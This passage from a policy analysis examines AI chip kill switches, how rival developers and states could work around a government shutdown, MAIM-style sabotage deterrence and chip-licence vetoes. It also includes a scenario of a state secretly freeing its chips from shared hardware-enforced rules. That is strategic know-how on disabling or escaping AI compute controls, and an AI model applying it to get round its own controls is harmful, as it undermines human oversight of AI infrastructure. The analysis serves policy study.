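The most dangerous time might be the shutdown itself. The lead model compares the survivor's newest system with the ones its rivals had on the day they stopped, but those rivals can't run their systems while the order stands. A hospital or an electricity company under attack would have to rely on the best model it could still get. If that is an open model, the survivor is about four months ahead on the first day, before it has trained anything new. If the organisation's security staff had relied on a stopped model, they would have to rebuild their defences around a weaker one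 during the emergency or ask the survivor for help.

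## How rivals could retaliate, work around a shutdown or recover

The monopoly argument's last premise is that the monopoly outlasts the crisis, which rivals would try to prevent. A developer whose chips have been switched off can go to court, move to chips that still run, retaliate, or find a new supply of chips that nobody else can switch off. A court can sometimes help within days, while a new chip supply takes years. A company in the switch-holder's own country has to rely mostly on courts and chips that still run. A nuclear-armed state can threaten things that the switch-holder values more than a lead in AI.

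### Courts, customers and allies

Nayara Energy got its Microsoft accounts back in about a week by suing, but a government order is harder to reverse than a private supplier's decision. A judge willing to overrule officials on national security can suspend an order within days, but a full ruling could easily take longer than the shutdown. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could spend the first week waiting for the secretary of homeland security to reconsider. Still, a frontier developer delayed by three months could catch up with one good release.

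Political pressure may work faster than a court ruling. Anthropic's concessions and official worries about the wider industry probably did more than the lawsuit to bring back Fable 5. But Anthropic had well-placed customers and investors, and nobody had died. A developer whose model had just shut down hospitals would have less political support.

American courts are much less useful to a foreign developer. Its government can complain, bargain or threaten trade measures, but these might take weeks to work or might never work.

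### Moving to chips that still run

A developer that loses its computing power can resume work wherever it finds working chips. If one cloud company has closed its account, it can move to another with spare capacity. If a kill switch has disabled all of Nvidia's chips, it has to adapt its software to another manufacturer's chips, which may now take only days with AI's help.

Chips would be scarcer than engineering time. CSIS points out that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so they have some spare capacity. But if every Nvidia chip were shut down, all of Nvidia's users would be bidding for that capacity, and the developer still running could bid too. A rich developer might restore part of its service within days but wait months for enough chips to train a new model.

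If a government order names a developer or its model, switching to other chips in the same country doesn't help, because the order covers those too. The developer could try to move abroad, but officials might then say that it needs an export licence to send the model's weights out of the country.

A state can ignore another country's export laws and obtain chips through smuggling. CSIS cites estimates that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. It says the Chinese developer DeepSeek built competitive models with a mix of chips bought before the ban, sanctioned imports and smuggled hardware. Kellerman cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, enough to supply 10% of the country's training capacity, with higher estimates reaching 40%. But smuggling would work less well against an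 off-switch than against an export ban, because a smuggled chip that needed an operating licence would stop when its allowance ran out.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A company can retaliate only by withholding something the survivor needs. If SpaceX were the last developer running, Google could stop renting chips from it, which would hurt SpaceX because it depends heavily on rental income. Most developers have no such leverage over a competitor, and hacking a competitor's data center is a crime.

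States have hackers and missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to use both against any country that tries to dominate through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critical commentary, sets out the reasoning in three steps:

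1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence, meaning AI better than humans in nearly every domain, would probably dominate all the others.
2. The major powers know this and watch each other's progress.
3. When one gets close, the others disable its project, so a state that expects this has less reason to try.

Sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centers, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. To keep the standoff stable, states would tell each other what would trigger each step, build data centers far from cities and allow inspections.

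If a western and an eastern state each have one frontier cluster, the benefit of shutting down the other's cluster depends on whether the other state can retaliate. If only the western state can stop its rival's cluster, it can become the sole AI power whenever it likes. If the eastern state can do the same in return, the western state gains nothing by striking first, because its own cluster would stop too. To retaliate, the eastern state must still be able to strike after its cluster has stopped. It could do so with missiles, but not with a hacking operation run by AI agents on that cluster.

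*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) stresses that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works by pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and doesn't depend on retaliation. But a state whose chips have already been switched off has missed its chance to pre-empt, so it can only retaliate.

Mutual denial also works less well with more than two parties. If the United States and China shut down all the AI compute on each other's territory, roughly 18% of the compute supplied since 2022 would remain, by Epoch AI's figures, and whoever controlled it would be ahead of both countries.

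Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, gives little help to three American companies that an American order has stopped. No foreign government would attack a data center in Virginia to restore fair competition between American companies, but one might attack if the remaining company began to look like part of a national bid for dominance. The attack would be easier after the shutdown because there would be one developer to target instead of four. The American government would then have a reason to let the other three restart.

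### Whether anyone could see it coming

AI Frontiers doubts that states can observe each other well enough for MAIM to work. Spies can count chips and data centers, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 reportedly surprised senior American officials. A state might mistake a large cloud project for a race to superintelligence and attack it, or miss a real breakthrough. Either side might also attack first because it expects the other to attack on suspicion of a breakthrough. Spying adds to the danger because agents who monitor a rival's progress can also steal its methods. The Modern War Institute at West Point likewise thinks people overestimate how clearly great powers would see a rival nearing the threshold.

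These problems are serious for a strategy meant to catch a secret training run, but they matter less for a mass shutdown, which the victims would notice at once, though they may not know who ordered it. A state that secretly exempted its own clusters from the shutdown would be much harder to catch.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt to frontier AI development. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the MAIM proposal with seven conditions for successful deterrence, including a red line that a rival can monitor. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the red line, but MIRI thinks that comes too late and too gradually. A developer could automate a little more each month without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack.

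MIRI's other main objection is that sabotage only delays AI projects. If a model is corrupted, its developer can restore a saved copy, and operators can cut the power when they notice malware spreading. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued more slowly. If delay can't deter a state that hopes to rule the world, its rivals will have to threaten its cities or economy, which raises the risk of war.

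But delay may be enough to prevent a monopoly. If a shutdown delays the eastern state by three months and its sabotage delays the western state by three months, neither gains on the other. Sabotage that affected only 11% of the western clusters would cause a much shorter delay, so the eastern state would need a much more effective attack or repeated attacks. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask whether repeated sabotage would remain possible, since defenders fix each weakness once an attacker has used it. They think stability also requires each state to detect and stop a violation before the violator can turn it into a decisive gain.

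Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence and exists with or without MAIM. They say that in most projections rivals would have months or years to respond after AI research becomes fully automated. They also think a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and nobody has taken down the country's power grid with a cyberattack. This is reasonable evidence that a vague threat can deter an unmistakable attack, such as a mass shutdown, but weaker evidence that it can deter gradual progress inside a laboratory.

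They also concede that a country with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) similarly says that a gap of several months could be enough to provoke strikes on AI infrastructure. A nuclear-armed state therefore has a powerful deterrent against anyone switching off its chips, but if the deterrent fails, the result could be far worse than a monopoly.

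*Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what states can do and detect. Researchers at RAND have proposed relying less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience would block a monopoly as effectively as mutual vulnerability does if both sides had it. There would be a dangerous period if one side had protected its clusters and could still shut down the other's.

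### A veto on each other's chips

Aarne and Petrie propose a form of mutual denial that they describe as a less explosive version of MAIM, "both literally and figuratively". It would apply to chips that need operating licences. Each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI compute by refusing to sign the licences. They don't expect anyone to use this veto often. It is meant to give lagging states the leverage to make a leader slow down or share its technology.

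Refusing a signature kills nobody and is easy to reverse, so threatening to do it is more believable than threatening a missile strike. For the same reasons, a government might refuse one over a trade dispute. A veto that covered only new kinds of training run would not disrupt hospitals and banks, but chips that can distinguish such runs from ordinary work are harder to build.

A state could leave the arrangement gradually by making chips without the licence check. The other states would probably notice new factories and have time to respond. An agreement could also spread chip production across several countries so that no bloc could leave quickly.

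### When one state escapes the rules

A mutual veto between states fails badly if one of them can escape it. Aarne and Petrie consider an agreement in which chips enforce shared rules, for example by blocking the training of models above a certain size without safety checks. Every major state has to sign any change to the rules, so each has a veto. The software containing the rules also expires, perhaps after three months, so that nobody can keep using an old version.

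Suppose one state secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules. It could then take over in two stages:

1. It refuses to sign any change, so everyone else's chips stay bound by the old limits while its own train whatever it likes.
2. It keeps refusing until the software expires, at which point everyone else's chips lock down.

The first stage gives the state a development lead, and the second could give it a monopoly. Neither requires an attack or an announcement. The state would seem to others to be merely negotiating stubbornly until they discovered its secret training runs, and by then their chips might work for only a few more weeks.

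The agreement could let a majority extend the old software's life. The second stage would then fail, and the other states' existing services would keep running. But their chips would still be under the old limits, so the escaped state would keep gaining on them. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this disadvantage could make major states refuse to join.

Some researchers lean towards agreements in which chips report what they are doing but don't enforce the rules. If one state cheats and the others find out, they can immediately resume unrestricted work on their own chips, which limits the cheating state's lead. But the agreement could also collapse overnight into a race among states with huge amounts of unrestricted compute.

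### What a state gains by breaking the agreement first

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to test whether two blocs would keep an agreement on AI. Each can cooperate or secretly defect, and once one bloc discovers the other's defection, both race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, and winning the race is worth 1.5. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI. The expected value of defecting first is

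W × (1 − c) × q,

where W is the value of winning, c is the chance of catastrophe, and q is the first defector's chance of winning if no catastrophe happens.

With a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 75% chance of winning, this comes to 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125. Defecting is therefore very slightly better than cooperating. The agreement holds only if the first defector's chance of winning is below about 74%, which Aarne and Petrie round to 75% in their summary. (They also say that cooperation is stable whatever the chance of winning if c is greater than 1 ÷ W. By their own formula, the threshold should be 1 − 1 ÷ W, or one-third when winning is worth 1.5.)

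The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, defecting at the same odds is worth 1.35, and the agreement holds only if the first defector's chance of winning is below 56%. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a state that valued territory and other resources in proportion to their size would value winning at between 2 and 10, so a value of 2 is not extreme.

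The model can also show how an off-switch affects the incentives. Suppose, for illustration, that the defector's chance of winning rises to 95% if it alone can stop the other bloc's chips, and returns to 50% if each bloc can stop the other's.

| Case | Value of winning | First defector's chance of winning | Value of defecting, with a 10% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie's example | 1.5 | 75% | 1.01 |
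| Winning is worth more | 2 | 75% | 1.35 |
| Only the defector can stop the other's chips | 1.5 | 95% | 1.28 |
| Each can stop the other's chips | 1.5 | 50% | 0.68 |

If only one side can switch off the other's computing power, the chance of catastrophe must exceed about 30% for cooperation to be the better choice, but 10% is more than enough if both sides can. The table uses a fixed chance of catastrophe, though a real shutdown could lower it by ending the race or raise it by provoking a nuclear-armed rival.

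Aarne and Petrie's 10% figure is a judgement based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of outcomes as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They admit that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. Giving defeat a value above 0 would make defection more tempting, so the model probably overstates somewhat how safe cooperation is.

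### Building chips that nobody else can stop

A frontier developer can afford to design its own chip. CSIS puts the cost at more than $700 million for the most advanced generations, about as much as Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX in a week. But CSIS also says major changes to a chip usually take two to three years, so a developer that starts after a shutdown would get its chips too late to help in a stoppage of a few months. It would probably also still depend on TSMC to make them.

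States can try to build the factories too, but that takes even longer. Kellerman reports that the European Union committed €43 billion to raise its share of world chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030, and was on course to reach only 11.7%. China has invested heavily in chip companies such as Biren and Moore Threads. But according to Aarne and Petrie, no state yet has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips.

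An independent supply of chips does little to protect a state from a sudden shutdown, but it makes the off switch less useful in later years. A state that expects to lose the use of its imported chips has a strong reason to start making its own early, even if they are worse.

### What restrains a switch-holder beforehand

Buyers can also refuse chips that have a kill switch. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro argues that kill switches would raise costs for American chipmakers and make customers fear that Washington could shut down their clusters. American officials have objected to similar risks in Chinese-made cars and port cranes, and Castro expects even close allies to object to American chips on the same grounds.

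CSIS cites the case of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered or scaled back purchases of the F-35, an American fighter jet, partly over fears of American control through its software. Kellerman says the jet has no kill switch, but it depends on American maintenance, updates and intelligence. The case suggests that even the suspicion of a kill switch can reduce sales, though the jet's price also put buyers off.

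Suspicion has already caused trouble for Nvidia. In July 2025, Chinese regulators asked the company about alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, made for the Chinese market, that could track users or shut the chip down remotely. Nvidia denied that they existed. China also had a commercial motive for asking, since doubts about American chips help its own chipmakers.

A chipmaker that switched off three frontier developers' chips to help a fourth would lose three of its largest customers and frighten many others. That risk should be enough to deter a company in normal circumstances. It protects developers much less if the law requires a switch in every advanced chip, because buyers then can't get advanced chips without one. Officials who ordered a shutdown wouldn't bear the lost sales themselves, and a company that expected a lasting monopoly might accept them. Foreign governments can fund alternatives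 over many years, but an American developer that needs the best chips next month will probably buy them with the switch included.

### What a restart may not restore

A developer that gets its machines back after a shutdown may have lost researchers and customers it needs to compete. Its researchers can't run experiments during the shutdown, so the best of them have a reason to join the developer that still has working chips, and they would take much of their knowledge with them. Customers would also have to switch to that developer, and some might not return. For example, a hospital that rebuilt its cyber defences around the new model during an emergency might not pay to rebuild them again a few months later.

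A developer would still have bills to pay during a shutdown. At the full rate, three months of rent to SpaceX alone would cost Anthropic $9.3 billion for chips it couldn't use, unless the contract excused payment. Lenders might refuse to lend to a developer that officials could stop again. Google and Meta could draw on their advertising income, but a company that sells only AI might have to merge or sell its clusters. A state-backed Chinese developer would be less likely to run out of money and could recover from a much longer shutdown.

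No frontier developer has lost all its compute for months, so nobody knows how many of its staff and customers would return. RAND suggested in July 2026 that firms or nations that lost the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they were slightly better at withstanding shocks. A developer whose compute was shut off might do this if it had cash, loyal staff and several chip suppliers.

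The restrictions may also last. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. The American chip controls of October 2022, which were not an emergency measure, outlived the administration that wrote them and have since expanded. The order against Fable 5 kept it offline for only 19 days, but that order hurt a large American company and had a weak legal basis. After a deadly attack, officials might reopen the industry only to developers that met new safety rules. The survivor would be well placed to advise on those rules, and any that it already met would delay its rivals further.

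Rules built into chips could be even harder to remove. If every major state has to sign a change, the survivor's government can keep an emergency limit in place just by refusing to sign its repeal. An expiry date in a law ends the restriction, but a chip can lock down when the software containing its emergency rules expires, and stay locked until someone signs a replacement.
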